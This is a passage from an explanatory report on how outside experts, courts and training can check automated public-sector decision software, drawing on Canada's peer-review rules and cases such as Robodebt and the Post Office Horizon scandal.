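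People who look for patterns also need the authority to act on them. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, gives the example of software that regularly recommends too little home care for people with cerebral palsy. Front-line staff could raise the hours in each case, but the software would still recommend too few for the next claimant. The report calls for someone more senior to correct the software instead. Senior staff should also investigate if front-line staff suddenly stop overriding it.

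### When an organisation can't answer for itself

An organisation needs outside experts when it can't find an answer itself, when other people have good reason to doubt its answer, or when a mistake would do so much damage that one opinion isn't enough. Otherwise, it can rely on its own staff, such as the technicians and compliance officers a large employer may have. A manager who checks clocking-in data before issuing a lateness warning hardly needs an outside expert.

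The most obvious gap is technical skill. Pell's office employs people who know benefits law, but perhaps nobody who can draw a random sample of unflagged claims and estimate how much fraud the software misses. The office could hire a statistician or borrow one. It may also lose skills it now has. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice at the task, which can erode the expertise they need to oversee the AI.

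Having a statistician on staff won't help much if the organisation has a stake in what she finds. The Dutch tax authorities' search for fraud, for example, had to pay for itself. An employee who reported that most of the accusations were wrong would have threatened the budget of the programme she worked for. Her superiors might have ignored her, and outsiders would have had reason to doubt a more reassuring report.

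A second, independent examination is worth more when a mistake is harder to reverse, because even skilled and impartial staff can overlook something. For example, if VioGén, the Spanish police system, rates a woman's risk of domestic violence too low, the police may give her too little protection. If she is then attacked, an appeal cannot undo the harm.

Outside expertise also matters when specialists disagree about whether anyone can measure what the software claims to measure. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban consider AI poorly suited to judging whether someone "needs" a service or "intends" to deceive the government. An income discrepancy may come from a lie, a misunderstanding or a payroll transfer, which can all look the same in the tax data. A technician could confirm that software for detecting intent calculates its score correctly and still not know whether the score has anything to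 do with intent. The organisation should ask people who have studied the question, and more than one if they disagree.

Another warning sign is that everything the organisation knows about the software comes from the vendor. Suppose the vendor tells Pell's office that 89% of flags in its tests were correct. The office needs someone who can check whether the tests used a realistic mix of claims and who gains nothing from the sale. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also want senior staff to have access to technical experts independent of the vendor.

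Finally, an organisation may know too little about the lives of the people it makes decisions about. According to the same report, when software matches records from several databases, recipients are better placed than staff to notice an error because they know when a record isn't theirs. Pell could have explained the second employer in a sentence, while a professor of statistics who had never met anyone in her position might have had no reason to ask about it.

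If a system does little harm when it fails, a phone call to another office or a conversation with a few claimants may be enough to fill a gap in knowledge without a formal review. Severe effects can justify a formal review even when the organisation has competent staff and no obvious conflict of interest.

### Canada's peer review, step by step

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to obtain peer review, an assessment by experts who did not build the system, before they use many kinds of decision software. The directive comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for federal departments.

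The Directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers systems they developed or bought after April 2020 or have significantly modified since. A system is covered even if an official makes the final decision and the software only supplies a score, a summary or matched records, so Pell's fraud software would be covered if a federal department used it. The Directive does not cover calculations or clear legal rules, such as a minimum age of 18.

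The Directive also does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the law that created the agency, so it would not require a peer review if the agency ran a model like the Dutch tax authorities'. Departments that can't meet a requirement may apply for an exception.

The process starts with the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire on topics such as the system's design, data and effects. The department's answers produce a score that places the project at one of four levels. The table takes its descriptions of likely effects from the April 2023 text of the Directive and its numbers of experts from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

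| Level | Likely effects of a decision | Peer review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none; often reversible and brief | None |
| 2 | Moderate; often likely to be reversible and short-term | At least one expert |
| 3 | High; often ongoing and difficult to reverse | At least one expert |
| 4 | Very high; often irreversible and permanent | At least two experts and two independent reports |

A department can't lower a project's impact level by carrying out the safeguards that the level requires. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page explains that only a new assessment with updated information can change the level. But the department answers the questions about its own project, so peer reviewers begin by checking the answers. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. Peer reviewers never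 see a project that is wrongly rated level 1, so they can't catch the error that saves a department the most work. Departments must publish the assessment, which at least gives outsiders a chance to object.

The department then chooses its experts, who normally need at least five years of relevant work experience, although it may accept a combination of education and experience. They must also be able to get any security clearance the work requires. The guide calls for technical knowledge, such as statistics or machine learning, as well as knowledge of ethics, privacy, public policy or a similar field. Few people will have both, so the minimum of one expert at levels 2 and 3 looks too low. The guide strongly recommends several experts at every level that requires peer review, and recommends including people from affected groups where possible.

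The experts may come from universities, civil society organisations, companies or any level of government, or the department can use an advisory board specified by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. "Outside" therefore means outside the project, and preferably outside the department, but not necessarily outside government. Under the 2023 text of the Directive, departments could instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal, an option the guide doesn't mention. This seems a poor substitute for a review of the actual project, because journal referees judge whether an article deserves publication and may never see the department's staff training or appeal procedure.

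Before signing an agreement, the department must deal with conflicts of interest. Experts have to disclose any part they played in designing the system, any institutional or personal ties, and any payment for the review. The guide advises departments to pay fairly, to pay the expert's institution where possible, and to avoid reviewing each other's systems, since each could be lenient with the other. If the department can't resolve a conflict, it should find another expert. The Government of Canada's *Peer review statement of work template* includes a declaration for experts to sign, confirming that they have the necessary expertise and no relevant conflicts. However, the department that decides whether a conflict matters also wants to launch the system.

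The review has to happen late enough for the experts to see something close to the finished system, and early enough for the department to fix any problems they find. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for it, after the privacy assessment. A pilot counts as real use if its results contribute to decisions about real people, so the review should come before such a pilot too. This protects the people in the pilot, but the experts can't watch caseworkers use the system on live cases.

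The department gives the experts a large file, which should cover the system's purpose and limits, where humans intervene, where the data came from, the other models the department considered, the results of bias tests, the source code, and the instructions and training for staff. If the system came from a vendor, the department has to make sure the vendor's documents are available. The experts should also get access to the model "where possible". They assess the evidence without necessarily rerunning the software to reproduce its results.

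The experts' report must name them and the version of the model. It separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The department prepares a response with its corrective actions and commitments. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, a senior official, considers both documents before the launch.

The department then publishes the report in English and French on a government website before it starts using the system. If security, privacy or intellectual property concerns prevent this, it may publish a plain-language summary and explain why. The guide encourages departments to publish their response as well, but doesn't require it. Readers may therefore learn that the experts found a major issue without learning what the department did about it.

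The experts cannot veto a system. Under the 2023 text, a level 3 system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a level 4 system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The official and the Board can refuse, but both are part of government. Green's proposal would give the public or an elected body the final say.

### Do the reviews change anything?

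The Directive and the guides give no figures on how many departments have published a peer review or how often one led to a change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* discussed peer review in its chapter on challenges and risks, but it was a consultation paper, not the government's official view. The government amended the Directive in June 2025, after a fourth review. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the amendments strengthened transparency, senior officials' accountability, and testing and monitoring. That summary contains no information on whether peer reviews had improved any systems.

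Checking whether each major issue remained in the launched version would be more informative than counting published reviews or accepted recommendations. Departments publish reviews before launch, so if a department abandons a project after a damning draft, the review may never appear on the website. A count of published reviews could therefore miss the ones that prevented the most harm. A count of accepted recommendations could also mislead, since a department might accept nine about the wording of its notices and reject one about its data.

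Better records would help too. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides. Researchers could use these records to check whether peer reviewers had warned about problems that appeared later or approved the system without noticing them.

Canadian-style peer review could easily have missed the error in Pell's case. The experts would have read the office's description of its data, which would not have mentioned payroll transfers if nobody in the office knew about them. A good data specialist might have asked how the software identifies an employer, but a payroll clerk or a claimant who had been through a transfer would have been more likely to think of the problem. Under the guide, the office must consult the specialist but is only advised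 to consult the claimant.

### What different outsiders know

No single outsider could answer every question about Pell's software, and everyone who knows something useful also has interests of their own.

| Source | What they know best | Interest to allow for | What Pell's office could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | Research methods and what a field can measure | Publications, grants, sometimes money from vendors | Do past staff decisions work as a measure of fraud? |
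| Other public agencies | Similar programmes and their legal procedures | Lenient treatment of their own systems in return | How do you handle tax data that lists two employers? |
| Auditors | Checking records against stated criteria | More work from the client who pays them | Did caseworkers make the checks our procedure requires? |
| The vendor's engineers | The code, the data formats and changes between versions | Sales and their employer's reputation | How does the software recognise an employer? |
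| Professional bodies | What competent practice looks like | Members' jobs, pay and status | What should someone check before refusing a claim? |
| Advocates | Problems that recur across many clients | Their clients' benefits and their own campaigns | Which mistakes keep coming up in appeals? |
| People subject to the decisions | Their own records and circumstances | The result of their claims | Did you ever work for both companies? |

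An organisation shouldn't exclude everyone with an interest in the system. The vendor's engineers, for example, may be the only people who can explain what happens when two company numbers belong to one employer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban include developers among the people whose input oversight needs, but point out that developers may not be experts in benefits. The Canadian guide also encourages experts to talk to developers throughout the review, but treats work on the system's design as a possible conflict of interest for the experts themselves. This arrangement is sensible because the office can learn from the engineers how the software works while having somebody else judge whether it works well enough.

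Staff from other public agencies may already have security clearance and know the legal requirements for a benefits decision, which an academic might take weeks to learn. But they may share the office's assumptions. If every city treats an income gap as suspicious, an expert from another city may not question it. An academic or an advocate might be more useful in that case, even if they know less about the procedure.

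Advocates see a part of the process that officials often don't. A lawyer who has handled 50 appeals may notice that the refusal letters all leave out the same fact, while each claimant sees only one letter. Her clients are not a random sample, though, because people who received the correct decision rarely need a lawyer. She can therefore show the office that a problem exists, but the office would need its own data to estimate how common it is.

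*Rethinking the Loop* should be read with the same caution. The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub exists partly to fight benefit cuts that technology makes possible, and the report drew on a workshop and earlier research rather than new measurements. It also acknowledges that existing research doesn't settle which oversight methods suit benefits. Its claim that recipients can spot a wrongly matched record is still plausible, and an agency could test it by showing a sample of recipients the records it holds on them.

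### Paying and informing affected people

People who receive benefits can contribute only if the agency asks them early enough and tells them what they need to know. In the United States, agencies sometimes have to invite public comments on a new rule, but Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban object that this happens after the agency has settled its plans. A standard 30-day comment period may also be too short to understand a system that took years to develop. They want agencies to ask for input while officials are still deciding whether to use AI at all, and to keep asking after the system is in use.

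They also argue that recipients, or any oversight body they can join, should have formal powers. A body that can't approve or reject a system should at least be able to obtain information from the agency and its contractors, who otherwise generally don't have to answer questions. Members would need staff to explain technical documents. Otherwise, an agency could give a recipient a 200-page file, hear no objection and record that it had consulted the public.

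Members of such a body should also receive fair pay and money for costs such as childcare and travel. The report adds that this pay shouldn't count as income when an agency checks eligibility for benefits. Otherwise, a benefit recipient could lose part of her support because she helped the agency improve its software.

Much of what claimants know is easy to check, which matters because they want to be paid and some will probably criticise any system that might refuse them. Pell has a strong interest in showing that the second employer is a mistake, and the office can use her payslips to see whether she is right. Her opinion on where the threshold should be would be harder to evaluate, and the office shouldn't let her decide it alone. It also shouldn't assume that a few claimants speak for everyone. People who can attend an afternoon meeting may have different problems from people who work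 shifts, care for a relative or don't speak the office's language. The report therefore recommends a mix of surveys, remote and evening meetings, and direct observation of people using the system.

### Cost, delay and the shortage of experts

A small office may not be able to afford outside review. Suppose two experts each spend 15 days on a review at £800 a day, which comes to £24,000. An office with 10,000 claims a year would pay £2.40 per claim in the first year, but an office with 500 claims would pay £48. If 20 of these small offices used the same software and shared one review, each would pay £1,200, or £2.40 per claim. Canada's advisory board could provide shared reviews of this kind for federal departments.

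Offices could share experts to examine the model, the vendor's tests and the way the software handles employers. Each office would still have to check a sample of its own claims, because the proportion of flags that are correct depends on its claimants and threshold.

Cost is a weaker objection to outside review when an organisation adopts software to save money. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that agencies should count the cost of oversight when they decide whether to use AI, even if it cancels some of the expected savings. If a £24,000 review makes the system unaffordable, the savings were small to begin with, and the office might do better to spend its money on another caseworker. Cost is a much bigger obstacle for claimants, who, the report notes, usually can't afford an expert to examine a statistical model. A claimant who needs an expert witness for an appeal may therefore have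 to go without.

Delaying software for outside review can also hurt people. If the software would pay honest claimants sooner, a three-month review means three more months of slow payments. The delay costs the office money but spares some claimants a wrongful hold if the software would mostly stop payments for checking. An office can reduce the delay by planning for the review from the start. If it calls in experts a week before launch, it will be too late to act on almost any serious criticism.

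Confidentiality is a better reason to limit what the public sees than to keep experts out. Fraud teams don't want to reveal which patterns trigger a flag, claimants have a right to privacy and vendors want to protect their code. But experts can get security clearance, sign confidentiality agreements and work with data after the department has removed names. The IMA's visit to DWP shows that an outside body can look at confidential data on a fraud model. Canada's 2023 Directive also reserved the government's right to let outside parties examine a vendor's proprietary software when an audit or investigation requires it.

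Removing names from a file can also remove evidence that the expert needs. If a department deleted employers' names from Pell's file, an expert could no longer see that the two companies were related. The guide therefore asks the department and the expert to decide together whether altered data would still allow a proper review. Publishing a summary instead of the full report can also hide important information. The department writes the summary itself, in consultation with the expert, and could reduce a major criticism to a mild sentence.

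Experts can also become too close to the organisations they examine, a problem known as capture. A consultant who hopes for another contract has a reason to understate serious problems. Paying the consultant's institution rather than the consultant weakens this incentive, but doesn't remove it as long as the department chooses who gets the work. A central board could assign the experts instead, and rotate them so that nobody reviews the same department every year. The board might still grow sympathetic to departments it deals with constantly, which is a good reason to publish full reports under the experts' names, so that other specialists can see whose work is consistently lenient. A register of qualified auditors would widen the choice of experts but wouldn't stop a department from picking the most lenient one.

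The shortage of experts is the hardest problem to solve with money. According to *Rethinking the Loop*, even experts who can be reached may not have time to study a system before a deadline, and some systems are too opaque for experts to assess effectively. An opaque system still needs review, because if qualified people with full access can't tell whether it works, the office should hesitate to use it for refusals.

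When experts are scarce, it makes sense to use them in proportion to risk, as Canada does. Software that sorts routine letters can do without a formal review if mistakes only cause short delays, but software that can lead to an eviction should get one, even in a small office. The risk rating shouldn't depend entirely on the department's own answers, though. A central body could check a random sample of projects that scored 1, the lowest level. This would take far fewer experts than reviewing them all and would give departments a reason to answer honestly.

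Some outside knowledge is already in the office's files. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies supplement direct consultation with information from appeals and customer service calls. If Pell's office read last year's successful appeals and found six in which the tax data listed the same wages twice, it could take the problem to the vendor before paying an expert.

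## How do courts and tribunals review systems they cannot assess themselves?

Suppose the benefits office never reads those old appeals, and Joan Pell's own case reaches a tribunal. The judge knows benefits law but has never seen the fraud software and couldn't read its code. She may not need to if Pell brings payslips and a letter from her employer. The judge can see from these that there was no second job and allow the appeal without asking how the software arrived at 78. Her task is harder if Pell objects to the software itself, for instance by arguing that it wrongly flags people who change employer more often than it does other people. Neither Pell nor the judge can tell whether that is true, and the office may not know either.

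### How technical knowledge reaches a judge

Usually one side hires an expert witness, who studies the system, writes a report and answers the other side's questions. In England the expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client. But the client still picks the expert, and clients rarely hire one whose opinion would lose them the case.

Judges can also bring in an expert themselves. American federal judges may appoint one under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. In English civil courts, the judge can require both sides to share one expert, or can sit with an assessor, a specialist who advises the judge. An appointed expert isn't working for one side, but there may be no one else in court who can spot the expert's mistakes.

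An expert can do little without the system's records, so courts can order a party to disclose error logs, test results or source code. When a vendor objects that the code is a trade secret, the judge can limit who sees it. The expert might sign a confidentiality agreement, read the code on a computer with no internet connection, and describe only her conclusions in public. The person challenging the decision then has to trust a summary of evidence they can't see.

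Italy's highest administrative court said in 2019 that automated decision systems require technical, computing and statistical skills as well as legal ones, as Biber notes in *Between Humans and Machines* (2024). The court also insisted that judges still be able to fully review the rule behind such a decision. Hardly any judges have all those skills, so full review depends on who helps them and who pays for that help.

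### Who pays, and who has to prove what

The party who hires an expert normally pays the fee, at least at first. In the English civil courts the loser usually has to pay much of the winner's costs, so a claimant who loses may have to pay for the other side's expert too. In the United States each side usually pays its own costs. American civil rights law lets people who win against public officials recover their lawyers' fees, but usually not their experts' fees. Britain's social security tribunals are free and can't make a losing claimant pay the department's costs, but Pell would still need money to hire a statistician.

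The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If an office wants to recover money it says it overpaid Pell, it generally has to prove the overpayment. But if Pell asks a court to declare the office's use of the software unlawful, she has to prove her case, even though the office and its vendor hold nearly all the records.

### When disclosure fills the gap

In Idaho, a state formula set the care budgets of about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When some of their budgets fell and they asked why, the state said the formula was a trade secret. They sued in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the judge ordered the state to hand over the formula, which allowed the plaintiffs' experts to examine how the state had built it. Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho who brought the case, has said that officials had thrown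 out about two-thirds of their records because of errors and gaps. In 2016 the court held that the formula produced arbitrary results and denied people a fair procedure.

Disclosing the formula alone wouldn't have been enough in Idaho, because someone without statistical training could have read every line of it without realising that it was based on a third of the data.

Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm that sorted disabled people into groups, each with a fixed number of home care hours. Some people lost more than 20 hours a week. Their lawyer was Kevin De Liban, who later co-wrote *Rethinking the Loop*. According to a 2018 report by Colin Lecher in The Verge, the algorithm's designer found that the vendor had installed a version that didn't account for diabetes. The vendor's software also handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which mostly lowered people's hours. The designer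 had no reason to disparage the state's software and knew exactly what it should have done, so he was a better source on this point than almost any outside expert.

Yet the judges in the state court case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, didn't have to understand the algorithm. They ruled against the department because it hadn't properly told the public about the change or given people a chance to comment. The state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the department in 2017, and a judge struck the new rule down in 2018.

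### When nobody can explain the system

Courts have to do something even when the missing knowledge stays missing, and they have gone in opposite directions.

Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers who scored badly. SAS kept its formulas and code secret from both the district and the teachers. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers' expert testified that nobody could check a score without the formulas and code, and the district conceded that the scores couldn't be independently verified. The judge therefore didn't need to decide whether any score was wrong. He let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial, and wrote that the proper remedy for such secrecy is to overturn the policy while leaving the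 trade secrets intact. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that remained unverifiable.

In Wisconsin, a judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report from COMPAS, software that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, didn't reveal how the software weighed defendants' answers. Loomis called an expert, who testified that the court didn't know which population the software compared him with. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check his own answers and criminal record for mistakes and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court required future reports to carry written warnings, including one that the method is secret, but that warning doesn't enable a judge to tell whether a defendant's score is too high.

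One member of that court, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote separately that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, which the court turned down but she would have accepted. Northpointe had an interest in defending COMPAS, but its brief would have cost Loomis nothing, and his expert could have looked for weaknesses in it.

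*R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* concerned cameras that compared faces in Cardiff crowds with a police watchlist. Ed Bridges argued in part that the software might make more mistakes about women and ethnic minorities. Nobody in court could say whether it did, because the manufacturer kept its training data confidential. In 2020, England's Court of Appeal found no clear evidence of bias, but it ruled that the police had broken their legal duty to consider equality because they had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, either directly or through independent verification. The court held that the manufacturer's secrecy, though perhaps understandable, did not excuse the police. The police had also relied on an officer checking every match, but the judges replied that people make mistakes in identifying faces too.

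The gap in knowledge counted against the public body in Houston and Cardiff, but against the man in prison in Wisconsin. The British approach seems better when a public body has chosen its own software, because the body can ask questions before it buys and its citizens can't. A Dutch court took a similar approach in 2020. In a passage Biber quotes, it cited official advice that an administrative body can't properly justify decisions based partly on a self-learning system its staff don't understand.

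### What people can demand to know

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision (C-203/22). The case involved an Austrian customer who wanted to know why a mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The company must explain, in a concise and understandable form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation may be enough, such as "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for two years." That would help someone whose file contains the wrong address history.

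If a company claims that explaining a decision would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the company's interest against that of the person affected and decides how much the person may see. It must do this case by case, so a national law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. An authority without technical staff could struggle to work out which parts of a model the person needs to contest the result and which would only help a competitor.

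Sweden's law on public documents can lead to much fuller disclosure. Trelleborg automated some decisions on social assistance, and a journalist asked for the source code. According to Biber, the town called it a trade secret, but an administrative court of appeal ruled it a public document. Anyone can now have an expert read it, though most benefit claimants would probably find the short explanation that the EU court requires more useful.

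### A flaw that lawyers could find

Australia's Robodebt scheme took a person's yearly income from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, but the law based benefits on what the person had earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned $1,300 in each of 10 fortnights and claimed benefits only in the other 16, when she had no work and earned nothing. She was entitled to all of those benefits. Averaging her $13,000 over the year, though, gave her $500 of undeclared earnings in each fortnight she claimed, or $8,000 in all. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar she earned above $100 a fortnight, the scheme would calculate that she had been overpaid by $200 a fortnight and owed $3,200, when she owed nothing.

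Averaging income gives the right answer only for people whose income never changes, which excludes those who move in and out of work. Finding this out required only the Social Security Act and basic arithmetic. The scheme also told people to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips that were years old, even though the government was responsible for proving that they owed anything.

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging couldn't prove a debt, and he repeated this in later cases. The scheme continued for more than two years. His rulings bound the department only in the cases before him, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients and their advisers had no ruling to cite. The department could have appealed but didn't. An appeal would have risked a public defeat in a higher forum, whereas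 accepting each loss cost it only one debt. Most people who received a notice never went to a tribunal.

The department could end Federal Court cases in a similar way. When Madeleine Masterton sued, it dropped her debt before a judge could rule on the scheme. Deanna Amato's case produced an order in November 2019, after the government conceded that it had no proper basis for her debt. By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, a judge found when he later approved a settlement. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the law.

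None of those tribunal cases failed for lack of expertise. A department that loses on a point of law affecting thousands of people should have to either appeal or apply the ruling to all of them.

### The presumption that computers work

Unlike Robodebt's victims, who could see the arithmetic, Britain's subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run local post offices, couldn't see why the Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing from their branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting based on Horizon evidence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). That is more than 50 a year, compared with about eight a year in the previous 11 years. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024. By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received about £1.73 billion in redress, according to the Department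 for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept computer records out of criminal trials unless the prosecution showed that the computer had been working properly. According to the Law Gazette, Parliament repealed it after complaints that prosecutions could fail on technicalities and a recommendation from the Law Commission. Courts then fell back on a judge-made presumption that a computer was operating correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

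To show that Horizon's figures were wrong, a subpostmaster needed evidence that only the Post Office and Horizon's maker, Fujitsu, had. Lee Castleton couldn't afford a lawyer when the Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £26,000. In 2007 a judge ruled that he had to prove the accounts wrong, and ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs. Seema Misra did have a computer expert at her trial in 2010. He asked for the data he needed to test Horizon but didn't get all of it, so he could do little to help her, and the judge sent her to prison.

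Fujitsu's knowledge of errors in the Horizon system came out only after 555 subpostmasters sued as a group, using money from a litigation funder. Experts for both sides studied Fujitsu's internal records of known errors, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls.

People disagree about how much of the harm to blame on the presumption that computers are reliable. In *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a Post Office Scandal journalist reports knowing of no subpostmaster's case in which anybody quoted it. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the government has blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that a different presumption wouldn't stop a party from misleading a court. That is true, but the presumption can affect a case even if nobody quotes it, because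 a prosecutor who expects the court to trust the computer has little reason to open the error logs. If the Post Office had needed to prove that Horizon was reliable, its silence about bugs would have weakened its own case.

Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, points out that computer scientists do not accept a general presumption that software is reliable. Ministers from both main parties have nonetheless kept that presumption in law. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* quotes them as saying that almost every criminal case now involves computer evidence, and that a change could delay trials and burden prosecutors.

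PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project, addresses that worry by proposing three levels of scrutiny, with the most for complex probabilistic systems and the least for regulated devices that follow fixed rules. It would also move the burden of proof to the prosecution. Under this proposal, a police force could rely on an approved breath-testing device without calling an engineer each time. Horizon also followed fixed rules, but no regulator had approved it, so it presumably wouldn't have qualified for the lightest level.

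It would be simpler to bring back the old law, section 69. An amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill would have done so (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026), and the law reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on the need for such a safeguard. A reader who has worked as an expert witness since the early 1990s was less keen in a comment on the Post Office Scandal blog. He recalls that lawyers argued under the old law over who was qualified to certify a computer, and that a store detective was the certifier in one famous case.

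The government has chosen a smaller step, which is to use the Criminal Procedure Rules that govern how criminal courts run their cases. Parallel Parliament recorded peers discussing this plan in the House of Lords in March 2026. One complained that it left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place, and Baroness Kidron called it a "quick fix". The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included rules to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for admitting computer evidence. Such rules could make prosecutors say more about a system before trial, but they probably can't remove the presumption. The committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) record its view that it can't determine when expert evidence is admissible because that is a matter of common law, and the presumption is also common law.

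A defendant in England or Wales apparently still has to raise evidence of a fault before the prosecution must prove that its computer worked.

### Proposed Rule 707

American judges have been discussing a proposed rule, Rule 707, that would make the side offering computer evidence show that it is reliable. Under the existing Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that the expert's opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. That covers AI output if an expert relies on it. It doesn't clearly cover output that a party presents without an expert, for example through a witness who ran a facial recognition search but doesn't know how the software works. Rule 707 would apply the same tests to that output.

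The proposed rule is on hold. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026, and in May the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) declined to recommend the rule for now and rewrote it. In June, the committee that oversees the Advisory Committee agreed to send the proposal back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) mentions a small conference on the draft planned for autumn 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect.

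The American Bar Association considers the published version of the rule redundant, LexVisio reports. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers feared that it would let parties bring in AI evidence with no expert for the defence to question (NACDL, 2026, citing another group's phrase, "pathway for admission"). The new draft largely addresses this concern. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and could use other proof instead, such as independent test results, only in exceptional circumstances. It would also have to give the other side fair notice.

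The new draft is also narrower because it covers only "artificial intelligence", meaning systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, while the earlier one covered all "machine-generated" evidence. An accounting system like Horizon, which recorded transactions and added them up, would probably fall outside it. The rule wouldn't have helped Loomis either, because the federal rules don't bind state courts and mostly don't apply at sentencing. Benefits hearings generally don't follow the federal rules either.

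### Can ordinary law cope?

Cary Coglianese, an American administrative law scholar, and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that existing legal principles can accommodate government use of machine learning. The cases give this view considerable support. Judges asked about public notice in the case of Arkansas's algorithm, what the police had checked in the case of Cardiff's cameras, and what the statute said in the case of Robodebt. Courts have long experience with such questions about what officials did.

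Ordinary law is less effective when the procedure was sound but the model is faulty. A court can't infer from a proper consultation that a risk score is accurate. In Idaho, experts had to show what was wrong with the data, and in Wisconsin, the court never learned how the score was calculated.

The other view is that individuals can't afford this kind of litigation, even if the law is suitable. A teachers' union backed the Houston case, the ACLU backed the one in Idaho, a legal aid organisation backed the one in Arkansas, and Liberty backed the one in Cardiff. The Post Office spent more than £100 million fighting the subpostmasters' claims, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The 555 subpostmasters who beat it settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal and funding costs. The expert witness who commented on the blog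 says that defendants on legal aid may struggle to find a suitable expert, and that parties can resist disclosure until it becomes too expensive to pursue.

Famous wins are also a poor guide to how often people succeed, because people who can't find a lawyer or an expert don't get as far as a judgment. The affordability objection is therefore probably stronger than the reported cases suggest. It is a reason to change who has to produce the technical evidence, but it doesn't show that the legal tests are wrong.

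Few agencies have the expertise to build such software, so they buy it, and they should expect that a court may one day examine the choice. In *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability* (2021), Coglianese and Lampmann argued that careful contracts could protect an agency in a later lawsuit as well as the people its software affects. They didn't test whether claimants could afford to sue. But an agency can answer a judge's questions if it has obtained the vendor's test results and a right to explanations in advance. Without them, it may end up in the position of Houston's school district.

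Pell's tribunal could use the same logic without a new law. It could ask the office how the software recognises an employer and what the office has done to check for duplicate wages. If the office can't answer, the judge can give the score no weight and decide the case on the payslips, and Pell wouldn't need an expert.

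## How can guidance, training and certification produce capable reviewers?

Joan Pell's tribunal can disregard a score that the benefits office can't explain, but it would be better for everyone if a caseworker removed the mistaken flag before she had to appeal. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of what new guidance would achieve, cites a government survey of British organisations that use AI. In that survey, 84% said they check the output and only 2% reported no oversight. These answers are self-reported and don't show whether the checks catch errors.

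The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, lists about 40 measures for EU institutions. The ICO's *Human review*, part of a British toolkit for AI audits, covers many of the same topics, and neither has a pass mark. The EDPS warns that its checklist is for self-assessment and isn't a formal test of compliance, so an office that ticked every box could still be breaking the law. It could also have poor reviewers, because most of the boxes concern the office's arrangements rather than its reviewers' results.

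### A programme for the benefits office

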